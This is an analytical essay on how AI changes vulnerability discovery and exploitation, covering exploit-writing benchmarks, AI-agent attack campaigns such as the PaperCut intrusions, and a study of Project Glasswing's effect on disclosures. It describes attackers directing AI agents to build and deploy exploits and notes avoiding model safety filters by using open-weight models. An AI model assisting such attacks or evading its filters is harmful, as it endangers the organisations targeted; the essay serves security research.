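Chauvin argues that AI will eventually favour defenders in finding flaws, after a difficult 2026 and 2027. Until recently, finding flaws took so much skilled labour that each side searched only a small part of the world's code. Anthropic reports that many of the flaws its model Mythos Preview found were ten or twenty years old, and that one in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, was 27 years old. Fuzzing, which automatically tests programs with many unusual inputs, did not remove this limit, because people have to set it up separately for each program.

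Attackers can use a flaw as a zero-day if they have found it and defenders have not. When both sides search only a little, they rarely find the same flaws. AI makes it easy to search thoroughly, and if defenders find every flaw, attackers have no zero-days left.

The transition could be hard because attackers may find flaws that defenders miss. Suppose attackers find a share *a* of 1,000 flaws and defenders independently find a share *d*. The number known only to attackers would then be about 1,000 × *a* × (1 − *d*).

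| Attackers find | Defenders find | Known only to attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 48 |
| 5% | 80% | 10 |
| 50% | 50% | 250 |
| 80% | 80% | 160 |
| 95% | 95% | 48 |

If both sides improve together, the stock of flaws known only to attackers grows until each side finds half of the flaws. It returns to its original size only when each side finds 95%. Defenders do far better if they get the stronger tools first and finish patching before attackers catch up.

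Chauvin also expects slow patching to make the transition difficult. When defenders fix a flaw in released software, the flaw becomes public, and many industrial and internet-connected devices rarely or never receive updates. Chauvin thinks AI's ability to write exploits mostly helps attackers, although defenders can use working exploits to decide which reports are serious. Even after flaws become scarce, AI could keep helping intruders inside a victim's network. Chauvin thinks such intrusions could multiply the cost of cybercrime to vulnerable people by ten or more.

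Chauvin estimates that Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and methods, found 70–80% of the severe flaws in the code it reviewed. Chauvin reasons that most severe flaws are easy to spot once someone reads the right code. Some kinds may be harder, such as those that depend on the exact timing of two operations. If the estimate is right, no later model will find as many old flaws, because fewer remain.

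The supply of undiscovered flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, does not yet look exhausted. In September, TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026) described a steep rise in kernel CVEs. In November, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reported that a single run costing $1.2 million had confirmed 948 flaws that let an ordinary user take control of a Linux machine. According to *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026), people were already discussing a third of them publicly, which leaves about 630 that were not yet public. If those were no more than 30% of the original stock of such flaws, earlier searches must have removed at least 1,500. That is possible, but OpenAI also reports that stronger models find more, so its run may not have found everything.

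Whether a search runs out of flaws depends on how quickly new finds become rarer. Lohn and Jackson describe the discovery rate as proportional to *t*^(−*α*), where *t* is the time spent searching. If *α* is above 1, the total number of flaws found approaches a limit. For simple fuzzers, *α* was between 2 and 4, and at 2 a fuzzer makes 98% of its finds in the first year. For human researchers in reward programmes, *α* was about 0.4. With the paper's other inputs, these researchers would find about 97 flaws in a program in the first year and another 320 over the next nine.

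If AI finds flaws the way fuzzers do, checking software before release could remove nearly everything attackers would later find with the same tool. If it finds them the way human researchers do, new flaws will keep appearing for years. Running one model on the same code repeatedly, and then running a stronger one, would show which comparison is closer.

Even a finite stock of flaws can take a long time to clear. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) is about attacks on AI systems, but its mathematics also applies to flaws in code. It proves that defenders eventually cover every attack in a finite set if each remaining attack has a fixed minimum chance of being discovered in every round, repairs work, and later updates don't undo them. With 1,000 flaws and a 5% chance per round, about half remain after 14 rounds, but it takes 231 rounds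 before the proof guarantees a 99% chance that none remain. If the set keeps growing without end, defenders still reach each flaw eventually, but at least one is always open.

**Overlap between searches.** The arithmetic above assumes that the two sides search independently. If attackers and defenders use the same AI model on the same code, Chauvin expects them to find many of the same flaws, which is good for defenders. Mitchell (2026) reports in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* that the security firm Echo tested three different models on three open-source projects. Of the 121 distinct issues found, 1 appeared in all three models' results, 20 in two models' results and 100 in only one model's.

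By these counts, each model found about 48 issues on average, and any two models had about eight in common. A defender using one model would have missed about 84% of the issues an attacker using another would have found, and a defender using two models would have missed 70% of those the third found. If the searches were independent and all issues equally easy to find, this overlap would imply about 300 issues in total, of which the three models together found 40%.

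This is evidence against relying on overlap between different models, but it comes from three projects, and many of the issues were minor. Echo also did not test whether two searches with the same model agree. A third of OpenAI's Linux flaws were publicly discussed, which suggests more overlap in code that many people search at once. Attackers can deliberately reduce the overlap, as they already do with fuzzing by concentrating on code that nobody has fuzzed.

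**Checking new code before release.** Faghani objects to treating the stock of flaws as fixed, because every release can add new ones. Suppose programmers release 100 flaws a year and defenders find half of the existing ones each year. The stock settles at about 200. If defenders search five times as hard, it settles at about 40. But they still find 100 flaws a year in released software, and users still have to install fixes for all of them.

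Searching code for flaws before release also reduces that burden. If the search catches 80% of new flaws, only 20 a year reach users. Chauvin expects these checks to make new code largely free of flaws, which would make pre-release searching the strongest part of the case that AI favours defenders. The benefit would be smaller if AI also led companies to release much more code, or if they released it without waiting for the checks.

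Chauvin's forecast is plausible for well-maintained software whose makers search it thoroughly for vulnerabilities and whose users update quickly, but much less plausible for old devices. Lohn examined nine proposed advantages for attackers and nine for defenders, and found no single answer to which side AI will favour overall.

### What each change would do to the data

The table below shows how common measurements would change if each change happened on its own. It assumes that a flaw is disclosed on the day its fix is released, and that a zero-day is a flaw attacked before that day. An asterisk marks a prediction shared by another change in the table, which means the two changes cannot be distinguished by that measurement alone.

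| Only change | Delay from fix to first recorded attack (n-days) | N-days recorded | Zero-days recorded | New CVEs | Systems unpatched 30 days after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster exploit writing | Shorter* | More* | Same | Same | Same |
| More discovery by attackers | Same | Same | More* | Same | Same |
| More discovery by defenders | Same | More* | Fewer* | More | More, if staff cannot keep up |
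| Faster fixes from makers | Shorter* | More* | Fewer* | Same | Same |
| Faster installation | Same | Same | Same | Same | Fewer |
| Better detection of attacks | Shorter* | More* | More* | Same | Same |

Releasing fixes sooner can make attackers look faster even though it reduces exposure. If attackers first use a flaw on 10 June and the maker releases the fix on 12 June, the flaw is a zero-day. If the maker releases it on 8 June, the flaw becomes an n-day with a two-day delay, which lowers the average time-to-exploit for n-days. Installing fixes sooner protects many systems but may leave every time-to-exploit figure unchanged, since those figures record only the first attack.

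Several of these changes are probably happening at once, which makes them harder to separate. If AI helps attackers write exploits and discover flaws, n-day delays shorten and the numbers of n-days and zero-days both rise. Better detection alone produces the same pattern in all five measurements, so it is impossible to tell from these data whether attackers or investigators improved.

Distinguishing faster attacks from better detection requires a source whose ability to detect attacks has not changed, such as a set of honeypots that has run the same software and detection rules for years. If attacks on newly disclosed flaws reach those honeypots sooner than they used to, better detection cannot be the reason.

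## Testing whether AI has sped up attackers

Two kinds of evidence are more directly about AI than the dates of first attacks: controlled tests in which AI agents write exploits, and real attacks in which investigators recovered traces of the attacker's AI tools.

### How long people take to write an exploit

The usual human baseline is a median of 22 days from the discovery of a flaw to a fully working exploit. Ablon and Bogart (2017) calculated it for the research organisation RAND in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, using a private group of exploit developers' records of 159 exploits. About 31% took a week or less, 71% took a month or less, and 10% took more than 90 days, with the slowest taking 955 days.

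These figures measure calendar time, not hours worked. A developer might work on a flaw for a few weeks, set it aside for months and return to it when a customer asked. Some customers also wanted an exploit that worked on several versions of a program. All 159 cases are finished exploits, so the median doesn't measure how often skilled people fail.

*From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study that comes closer to measuring labour. In that study, 43 participants took over 3,600 hours to reproduce 368 memory flaws in Linux, or about ten hours per flaw.

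A third baseline appears to be wrong. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, write that 16 of the 25 n-days in Mandiant's 2020 analysis took a month or more to exploit, but Mandiant's percentages imply that attackers exploited about 16 of the 25 within a month of the fix.

### What AI agents achieve in controlled tests

Four groups of researchers have tested AI agents on known flaws, and each group gave the agents different material to start from.

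Ullah and colleagues built CVE-Genie, a team of AI agents that starts from a CVE record, collects the source code, the patch and any published advice, then rebuilds the vulnerable program and tries to reproduce the flaw. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave agents an input that triggered the flaw and asked them to turn it into an exploit that runs the attacker's own commands. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) supplied the patches for flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic supplied patches for Firefox and the Windows kernel. For Windows, the agents had compiled programs but no source code.

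The table gives the best result in each test. For all but the first, the best model was Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

| Test | Goal | Flaws | Successes | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ullah and colleagues | Reproduce the flaw | 841 | 428 (51%) | 18 minutes per success | $2.77 per CVE |
| Wang and colleagues, defences off | Run commands | 898 | 157 (17%) | 55 minutes per success | – |
| Wang and colleagues, defences on | Run commands | 898 | 45 (5%) | – | – |
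| Lee and Brumley, defences on | Run commands | 41 | 18 (44%) | Limit of 300 turns | – |
| Xiao and colleagues, Firefox | Run commands | 18 | 8 (44%) | All within about 12 hours | – |
| Xiao and colleagues, Windows | Take full control from an ordinary account | 21 | 8 (38%) | Hours | $15,700 in total |

CVE-Genie has the highest success rate largely because its task was the easiest. Reproducing a flaw can mean only making a program crash, and the published advisories often included a demonstration that the agents could adapt. Much of the difficulty was in getting old software to run. In a pilot with 60 CVEs, the best model at this step got the software running for only 32.

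The $2.77 cost is probably an average over all attempts, since successes cost about $2 and failures up to $4. If so, each reproduced flaw cost about $5.40, still far less than ten hours of an expert's time. The agents ran on OpenAI models from 2025 that are now well out of date.

Wang and colleagues ran their main test with standard defences switched off, including the random placement of programs in memory. When they repeated the successful cases with the defences on, 45 of Mythos Preview's 157 exploits still worked, as did 21 of the 120 from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Some of the 898 flaws in the test may be impossible to exploit, so a perfect score may not have been achievable.

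Comparing the 55 minutes with RAND's 22 days does not show that AI is hundreds of times faster, because the test stopped every attempt after two hours. No success could have taken longer, and the other 741 flaws have no recorded time. This is right truncation again, with a very short follow-up. When Wang and colleagues extended the limit to six hours, Mythos Preview kept producing new exploits well after the second hour.

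Failed attempts also add to the cost of each working exploit. GPT-5.5 cost about $23 for each flaw it exploited, but an average of $35 per flaw across all 898. Dividing the total cost by the number of working exploits gives about $260 each.

The Anthropic tests come closest to what an attacker does when a fix appears. Mythos Preview finished its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour. Mozilla adds Firefox fixes to its public source code before users receive them, and the median gap for the 18 patches in the test was 19 days. Someone watching the code could therefore have had an exploit more than two weeks before anyone could install the fix.

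On Windows, each of the eight exploits cost about $2,000. Xiao and colleagues compare the time taken to build them with the schedule of Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of a company's enrolled devices and forces a restart on day 11. Mythos Preview would have finished all eight exploits before then. However, they work only for an intruder who already has an ordinary account on the machine.

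The Windows test also casts doubt on the common practice of first patching the flaws rated most likely to be exploited. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and used one of the "unlikely" ones to take full control of the machine.

### Stronger models and what attackers can obtain

Lee and Brumley tested eight publicly available models alongside Mythos Preview. Only GPT-5.5 completed an exploit, for a single flaw, and only when it ran inside OpenAI's agent software. Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of each of these flaws, which roughly indicates what this work is worth when people do it.

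The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses ExploitBench to rate models. Mosk reports scores of 57.2 for Mythos Preview, 40.7 for GPT-5.5, 38.1 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 21.4 for the Chinese model GLM-5.2. The scores must include credit for partial progress, since GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 after completing so little, and they are not percentages of flaws exploited.

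Later models do better. The leaderboard site LLM Stats lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 78%, which it describes as the share of challenges completed. That would be 32 of the 41 flaws, compared with 18 for Mythos Preview. If the 78% is actually a partial-credit score, it should be compared with Mythos Preview's 57.2, and the improvement is still large. OpenAI's November search of the Linux kernel cost about $1,270 per flaw found and confirmed, though confirming a flaw may take less work than writing a reliable exploit.

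ExploitBench is small, so modest differences between models mean little. If its 41 flaws were a random sample, 18 successes would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 30% to 59%. CAISI rates the Chinese model Kimi K3 on this benchmark alone, so it gives that model a wider margin of error than others.

Most attackers could not have used the best models in these tests. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, and *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's skill at writing exploits as one of the main reasons. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 with its safety filters off. With the default filters on and their standard instructions, it made no progress towards an exploit on any flaw.

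An attacker can avoid such filters by running a model with downloadable weights. GLM-5.1, the only such model in Wang and colleagues' test, exploited only 4 of the 898 flaws. But such models may soon catch up. Mosk cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that two Chinese models performed similarly on cyber tasks to US models released four to seven months earlier.

### What a laboratory exploit leaves out

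An exploit is one step in an attack. Xiao and colleagues note that an attacker must also find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Their Firefox test ran against the JavaScript engine alone, so a real attacker would also have had to get past the browser's other protections.

The tests also give the agent an exact copy of the vulnerable system to attack repeatedly. Real machines differ in version, settings and security software, and a failed attempt may alert the owner. Wang and colleagues point out that changing a Linux kernel setting can require a different exploit.

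None of the four tests gave human experts the same flaws under the same limits, so none measures how much AI speeds an expert up. A study could measure this by randomly assigning experts to work with or without AI and counting the exploits each group finishes in a week. Even that study would measure only what attackers could do, so it would not show whether real attacks have sped up.

### The PaperCut campaign

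The best-documented attack using AI so far took place in August and September 2026. On 27 August, PaperCut, which makes print management software for organisations, published an advisory about two flaws that together let an outsider run commands on a PaperCut server.

GreyNoise, a security firm that runs decoy machines worldwide, had been watching one attacker's server since early July, and its timeline of the campaign is unusually precise.

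| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 August, 14:44 | The attacker creates an empty workspace and downloads the advisory and the old and new versions of the software |
| 31 August, 15:54 | The agents compare the versions and develop exploits |
| 31 August, 18:39 | First break-in, at a server in Australia |
| 31 August, 21:00 | Full control of that victim's network |
| 1 September, 08:30 | The main campaign starts, and reaches 11 organisations in 26 seconds |
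| 2 September, 15:45 | Last recorded break-in |

The attacker first broke in just under four hours after starting work, using flaws that had been public for four days. In total, the attacker broke into at least 440 servers at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries.

The evidence of AI use is strong because it comes from the attacker's own systems. GreyNoise identified hundreds of agents running on Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents, with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. GreyNoise's timeline includes when the software prompted the attacker for permission to continue.

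A second firm found the same server by tracing an attack back to it. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* describes how the firm's staff stopped the attack, which targeted a PaperCut server, and found a directory that the attacker had left open to the public. Its files included progress notes in which an AI assistant recorded what "the user" had asked for, what had failed and what to try next.

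It is less clear how much time AI saved. The two flaws did not require the careful memory manipulation that makes browser and kernel exploits difficult, and the attacker also searched for exploit code that others had published. A skilled person might have written the same exploit in an afternoon.

Blackpoint Cyber thinks AI mainly reduced the human effort needed to run the campaign, rather than producing a new technique. One run included 517 targets. The attacker's files grouped 291 failures by cause so that later rounds could address each cause separately, and the software could retry unfinished targets up to 100 times. A person could do all of this, but would struggle to do it for hundreds of servers in two days without help.

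The attacker collected passwords or similar credentials from 280 of the 440 servers but took full control of the network at only 12 organisations. The number of organisations might have grown since, because the attacker had not returned to all the victims when GreyNoise last looked. Ordinary defences still helped, and a web firewall blocked the attack in at least one case.

Almost half of the servers, 204, belonged to schools and other educational bodies. Chauvin had argued that such victims used to be safe mainly because they were not worth an attacker's time, and that AI removes this protection. The PaperCut victims fit that argument, but GreyNoise offers the simpler explanation that many of PaperCut's customers are in education.

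The most important fact for patch latency data is that this attacker was not the first. Rapid7's *PaperCut NG/MF Critical Zero-Day Exploited in the Wild* (2026) had already reported attacks on 28 August, three days before the AI agents started, so the AI campaign did not affect PaperCut's time to exploit.

### PHP2Shell and the ARTEX agents

PHP2Shell is a pair of critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. Researchers found them in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026). PHP's developers disclosed and fixed them on 21 October. Moses reports on Amazon's security blog that the company's decoys recorded an attempt to use them on 17 October, four days earlier.

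AI therefore helped to find these flaws, but its part in the early attack is unknown. Defenders cannot tell from a request to a decoy how the sender worked out what to send. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026) describes how word of the flaws leaked before the fixes were ready. The attacker may have heard the rumour and given it to an AI agent, as the maintainer quoted by Schneier did with another flaw. But the attacker could also have got fuller details from the leak or found the flaws independently.

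By 26 October, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026). TechTarget reports that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, among others, temporarily limited access to their sites in response to the threat.

In a time-to-exploit series that counts from disclosure, PHP2Shell would appear as −4 days because of a single attempted attack on a decoy. That entry would look at least as alarming as the one for PaperCut, where attackers broke into hundreds of servers.

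Amazon also has direct evidence of criminals using AI. Between 3 October and 5 November, its decoys received requests from agents running on ARTEX, an open-source framework for testing network security. The requests contained the agents' working notes from criminal campaigns, so there is little doubt that these agents sent them.

In both the PaperCut and ARTEX cases, investigators could identify the use of AI because the attackers exposed the AI's notes. More careful attackers will not do that, so counts of confirmed AI attacks are likely to be too low. A rise in those counts could mean that investigators have learned what to look for.

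### Whether cheap exploit code leads to more attacks

If AI makes exploits easier to produce, that should matter only to the extent that a shortage of exploits was holding attackers back. The best available data on this question predate AI agents. Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction* covers almost 60,000 CVEs from 2017 to 2020 and combines scan data from nearly 500 organisations with records of detected attacks.

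Public exploit code existed for 6.5% of the CVEs, attackers used 3.7%, and 1.3% were in both groups. Attackers therefore used about 20% of the CVEs with public code but only 2.6% of those without it. Among the CVEs that attackers used, those with public code had almost 15 times as much attack activity, spread across six times as many organisations.

This does not prove that the code caused the attacks, because people write exploits for easily exploited flaws in popular software, and attackers prefer the same flaws. Even among flaws with exploit code, four fifths have no known attacks.

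In the best-known result, attack activity came an average of 98 days earlier when exploit code came out before the patch than when the patch came first. Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute considered whether early code only helped defenders notice attacks sooner. They found that detection rules took longer to appear in those cases, which counts against that explanation.

However, the 98 days are measured from the release of the patch, which automatically creates part of the difference. Suppose that someone publishes exploit code on 1 March and attacks come 100 days later on average. If the patch came out on 1 February, the average delay from patch to attack is 128 days. If it came out on 30 April, the delay is 40 days. Attacks appear to come 88 days earlier in the second case, although attackers took 100 days to use the code in both.

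The size of the shift also depends on how long analysts follow the flaws. The study's previous edition found 47 days, and the researchers warn that the gap keeps widening as the follow-up period gets longer.

Even without these problems, subtracting 98 days from current figures to allow for AI would be a mistake. The 98 days apply to code published before the patch, whereas an agent that works from a patch produces its exploit afterwards. AI-written exploits may also stay private. Public code reaches every attacker at once, but a private exploit helps only its maker, unless exploits have become cheap enough for everyone to make their own.

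The study does support a weaker claim, that attacks were far more common and widespread when exploit code was freely available. If even part of that link is causal, making exploits easier to obtain will lead to more attacks.

### The timing objection

The strongest argument against blaming AI for the fall in time to exploit is that it happened before models could reliably write exploits. Mandiant's mean time to exploit had dropped to five days for 2023 and below zero for 2024. In 2025, Ullah and colleagues still needed a specially designed team of agents to reproduce flaws, and none of the leading models they tried could do the whole job alone for even one CVE. Chauvin writes that before Mythos Preview, models had basically failed to write exploits for real targets.

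This objection holds against the claim that AI caused the decline up to 2024. Chatbots may have helped some attackers read code or write scripts in those years, but nothing in the tests suggests that they could have cut weeks from the average. The objection does not rule out an effect since then, because AI could have prolonged a decline that began for another reason.

Xiao and colleagues reply that AI expands the pool of people who can exploit a flaw before most systems have the fix. A job that once needed a scarce expert now needs a few thousand dollars and access to a model. This argument does not depend on the average.

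Time to exploit would not show such a change, because it depends only on the fastest attacker. Suppose that one expert group attacks a flaw on the day the fix comes out, and 20 less skilled groups follow on day 30. If AI lets those 20 groups attack on day 4 instead, the time to exploit is still zero days. But if half of the systems get the fix within 43 days, as in the earlier exposure calculation, 94% of systems are still unpatched when the 20 groups attack, up from 62%.

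PaperCut followed this pattern, as an unknown attacker came first and the AI-assisted one a few days later. But one campaign cannot establish a trend, and criminals were already exploiting new flaws on a large scale before AI agents existed. Testing the claim requires data that could also prove it wrong.

**Delay between the first and later attackers.** Operators of an unchanged set of decoys could record when the first, fifth and tenth independent attackers use each new flaw. If AI is increasing the number of capable attackers, the tenth should arrive sooner even when the first does not. The operators would need a reliable way to tell attackers apart, since one group can use many IP addresses.

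**Spread of attacks over time.** In the Kenna and Cyentia data, less than 0.2% of attack detections came on the first day that a detection rule existed, and activity then built up slowly over two years. Repeating the measurement on flaws from 2026 with the same sensors would show whether attacks now cluster in the first weeks.

AI should make the most difference where exploits used to require rare skill. Microsoft rates how likely each flaw is to be exploited, so the flaws it rates "less likely" or "unlikely" can serve as a test group. If attackers exploit a growing share of these flaws within the same number of days and without public exploit code, a good explanation is that exploits have become easier to write.

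**Number of flaws attacked.** If a lack of exploits was limiting attackers, AI should let them attack a larger share of new flaws. But the share exploited within 31 days was no higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. This is the best evidence against a large effect, though it counts a flaw with one attacker the same as a flaw with 50. The data also end in June 2026, before the PaperCut campaign and only weeks after the first tests in which a model could reliably write difficult exploits.

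## Testing whether AI has helped defenders find and fix flaws sooner

Defenders' use of AI is easier to study than attackers' because software companies publish records of the flaws they fix. The best evidence comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, the model that did best in most of the exploit-writing tests.

### Why Project Glasswing permits a comparison

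Anthropic announced the project on 7 April 2026. The twelve launch partners were Anthropic, Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, the chip makers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network equipment maker Cisco, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. They could use the model only for defensive work on their own software and open-source software. IBM announced in May that it had joined, and on 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations, which it did not name.

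Companies usually choose whether to adopt an AI tool, and those that care most about security may adopt it first. If they then fix more flaws, the tool may not be the reason. In this case the supplier, Anthropic, decided who got the tool. Its terms already barred companies controlled from China or Russia, so Huawei and Lenovo could not have joined. But Anthropic picked large US firms whose software much of the world depends on, so the selection was not random.

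Mosk, an economist at Queen Mary University of London, used the launch to compare firms with and without access. The data cover all 176,384 CVEs published between January 2024 and October 2026, plus 720 flaws that appear only in China's national database. About 12% of the CVEs affect one of the 13 Glasswing firms (the launch partners and IBM). The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, including many makers of routers, phones and network equipment. A second group is 26 large firms from elsewhere, such as Oracle, Adobe and Intel. Some of these firms may have gained access in June, so comparisons with them end in May.

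The method, difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed. Suppose that a firm with access disclosed 30 flaws a month before the launch and 90 afterwards, while a firm without access went from 10 to 15. Disclosures tripled at the firm with access, but something raised them by half even at the firm without it. Dividing 3 by 1.5 leaves a doubling that access may explain. The study does this for all the firms and months at once:

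log(1 + *N*) = firm effect + month effect + *β* × access

*N* is the number of flaws in a firm's products disclosed in a month. The firm effect accounts for lasting differences between firms, such as Microsoft's size, and the month effect accounts for whatever changed for everyone that month. Access is 1 for a Glasswing firm from the month it joined, and 0 otherwise. Disclosures at firms with access then grew by an extra factor of about e^*β*.

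The result is valid only if the two groups would have grown at the same proportional rate without the project. That can't be observed, but two checks support it. The groups did not diverge significantly in the months before the partners had the model, and a pretend launch in April 2025 produces an effect of about −3%, which is indistinguishable from zero.

### What changed at the firms with access

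Disclosures at the Glasswing firms rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms (*β* = 0.784) in the six months after the launch, or about 36 extra flaws per firm each month. The research group Epoch AI found a similar spike in serious flaws at 21 large organisations, though many are also Glasswing partners.

Among the flaws the firms found, high-impact ones rose by about 150%, and those that an attacker could use over the internet without an account roughly doubled. Flaws such as missing permission checks rose about as much as memory errors. AI can easily confirm a memory error by making the program crash, but finding a missing permission check requires understanding what the software is meant to do.

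The Glasswing firms do not seem to have been clearing out old reports. A company normally reserves a CVE identifier when it accepts a report or confirms a flaw. At these firms, the median time from reservation to publication fell from 75 days to 22, while the number of flaws that had waited over 90 days did not change. However, a company that finds a flaw itself may reserve the identifier only once the fix is ready, so the 22-day median does not measure how quickly the firms wrote fixes.

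It is less clear how much of the rise came from Mythos Preview. The table shows who found the flaws at an average Glasswing firm.

| Finder | Flaws per month before | Flaws per month after | Share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's own team | 4 | 32 | 32% |
| Outside researchers | 18 | 54 | 42% |
| Unknown | 7 | 30 | 26% |

The outside researchers did not have Mythos Preview, but they account for more of the rise than the firms' own teams do. Many were newcomers who had not been credited with finding a flaw in 2024. They may have been using publicly available models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 to the public in February 2026, and when Mosk allows for a separate effect from that month, the estimated effect of access to Mythos Preview falls from 120% to about 63%. The split between the two effects is rough, because the launch partners were already using Mythos Preview in March.

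Which model defenders used matters little to the question of whether AI helps them. The comparison also leaves out part of AI's total effect, because the Chinese firms had capable domestic models.

Established outside researchers who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code in 2024 reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese firms. They were no more likely to stop reporting flaws. Part of the decline may continue an earlier trend, but the shift in where they searched suggests that some of the benefit reached companies without the model.

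### Whether fixing kept up

If AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them, fixes should take longer. Mosk found no sign of this in reports from the Zero Day Initiative, which the security firm Trend Micro runs to pass researchers' findings to software makers. The Glasswing firms typically took about 110 days to fix these flaws before the launch. Afterwards they were about 28% faster relative to other makers, though this could be chance. The estimate rules out a slowdown of more than about 13%.

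Data from the Zero Day Initiative are weak evidence on whether flaws are being fixed sooner. The Initiative publishes its advisory once the maker has released a fix, so a flaw that is still open has no recorded fix time. The reports run to June 2026 and the data end in October, so a flaw reported in mid-June that takes 200 days to fix is missing, while one reported the previous October with the same delay is included. This right truncation can hide a slowdown among the hardest fixes. The estimated change in the share fixed within 90 days also rules out almost nothing, because it ranges from a fall of 28 percentage points to a rise of 55, and the share was only 28% to begin with.

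At the next stage, the teams that package software for Linux users at Debian, Ubuntu, Red Hat and SUSE did not have Mythos Preview. Their median delay in shipping fixes for Glasswing firms' flaws still stayed at one day after publication. Before the launch, they fixed 83% of these flaws within 90 days, and that share did not fall by more than about 11 points afterwards.

Both tests leave out flaws that the firms have found but not published. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws within a month. By the summer the 13 firms were publishing about 1,900 flaws of all kinds a month, up from about 340 before the launch. Even at that rate, they would need more than five months to publish ten thousand flaws if nobody found any more.

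### Fewer attacks, or the same attacks among more flaws

More disclosures could help attackers, who learn about a flaw when the fix comes out. The study therefore counts how many flaws attackers exploited within a fixed number of days after publication. It takes the date of the first attack from CISA's and VulnCheck's catalogues. It treats a flaw as a zero-day if evidence of exploitation dates from the day the CVE was published or earlier.

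The table shows the estimated changes at the Glasswing firms relative to each comparison group. An asterisk marks estimates that chance could easily explain.

| Measure | Against Chinese firms | Against large non-Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Share exploited within one month | 0.9 points lower, from 1.4% | 0.6 points lower, from 1.6%* |
| Share exploited within three months | 0.8 points lower, from 1.7%* | 1.2 points lower, from 1.9% |
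| Zero-day share | 0.8 points lower, from 1.2% | 0.9 points lower, from 1.4% |
| Number exploited within three months | – | 34% lower* |
| Number with public exploit code within three months | – | 65% higher |

Relative to the Chinese firms, the share of flaws exploited within a month fell by about two thirds and the zero-day share by about 70%. These falls don't show that AI prevented most attacks, because a share can also fall when its denominator grows. Suppose a group of firms discloses 400 flaws a month, and attackers are already using four of them at publication. If the firms start scanning their code with AI and disclose 880 a month, and attackers are still using four at publication, the zero-day share falls from 1% to about 0.45%.

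| Case | Flaws disclosed | Zero-days | Zero-day share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before scanning | 400 | 4 | 1.0% |
| Dilution | 880 | 4 | 0.45% |
| Prevention | 880 | 2 | 0.23% |

With dilution, the share of known flaws that are zero-days falls by more than half, but attackers use as many flaws as before. This is almost bound to happen when firms scan more code, because scanning can find a flaw before anyone detects an attack, whereas companies learn about many zero-days only through an attack that someone detects. Only a drop in the number of zero-days would indicate that defenders are preventing attacks.

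The number of exploited flaws did not clearly change. Within three months of publication, attackers had exploited about 6.5 of the flaws that the Glasswing firms disclosed each month, both before and after the launch. The rise in disclosures alone can explain the size of the fall in the share of flaws exploited. If the number of exploited flaws stays constant while disclosures rise by 120%, the share falls by 55%. If disclosures quadruple, as the Glasswing firms' did before any adjustment for the comparison group, the share falls by 75%. The observed fall of about two thirds is between these two figures.

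The number of flaws exploited within three months may have changed by too little to detect. The best estimate is a 34% fall, but the 95% range runs from a 68% fall to a 38% rise. Mosk writes that the counts rule out a doubling of attacks. That holds for the three-month total but not for n-days alone, where the range runs from a 78% fall to almost a tripling.

Any preventive effect may also take longer to appear, because attackers probably developed most of the zero-days they used in mid-2026 before the launch. The Glasswing firms have only about four zero-days a month, or 24 in six months. A fall to 16 would be a real gain for defenders, but it could easily happen by chance.

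The study can't estimate whether attackers became quicker to exploit flaws after disclosure, because it has too few cases. In the period after the launch, attackers began exploiting only five of the Glasswing firms' flaws within the 90 days after publication.

Public exploit code rose by about 65% relative to the large non-Chinese firms, which was about as much as disclosures rose, but it rose less than disclosures relative to the Chinese firms. FIRST, an international association of security teams, publishes a daily score for each flaw's chance of exploitation, and by that measure the extra flaws looked as dangerous as earlier ones. One explanation is that attackers don't have time to use everything available, so they pick the most profitable flaws. If so, AI agents that do the work for them, as in the PaperCut campaign, could turn more of this code into attacks.

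### Weak points of the comparison

The treated group has only 13 firms, so one or two of them could drive the result. Mosk repeated the estimate, leaving out each firm in turn, and the increase in disclosures stayed between 100% and 139%. Estimating the effect separately for each firm and testing whether the average differs from zero gives a *p*-value of 0.002. Eleven of twelve methods for calculating the uncertainty exclude zero. The rise in disclosures is well supported. The exploitation results depend on far fewer events, and Mosk calls them suggestive.

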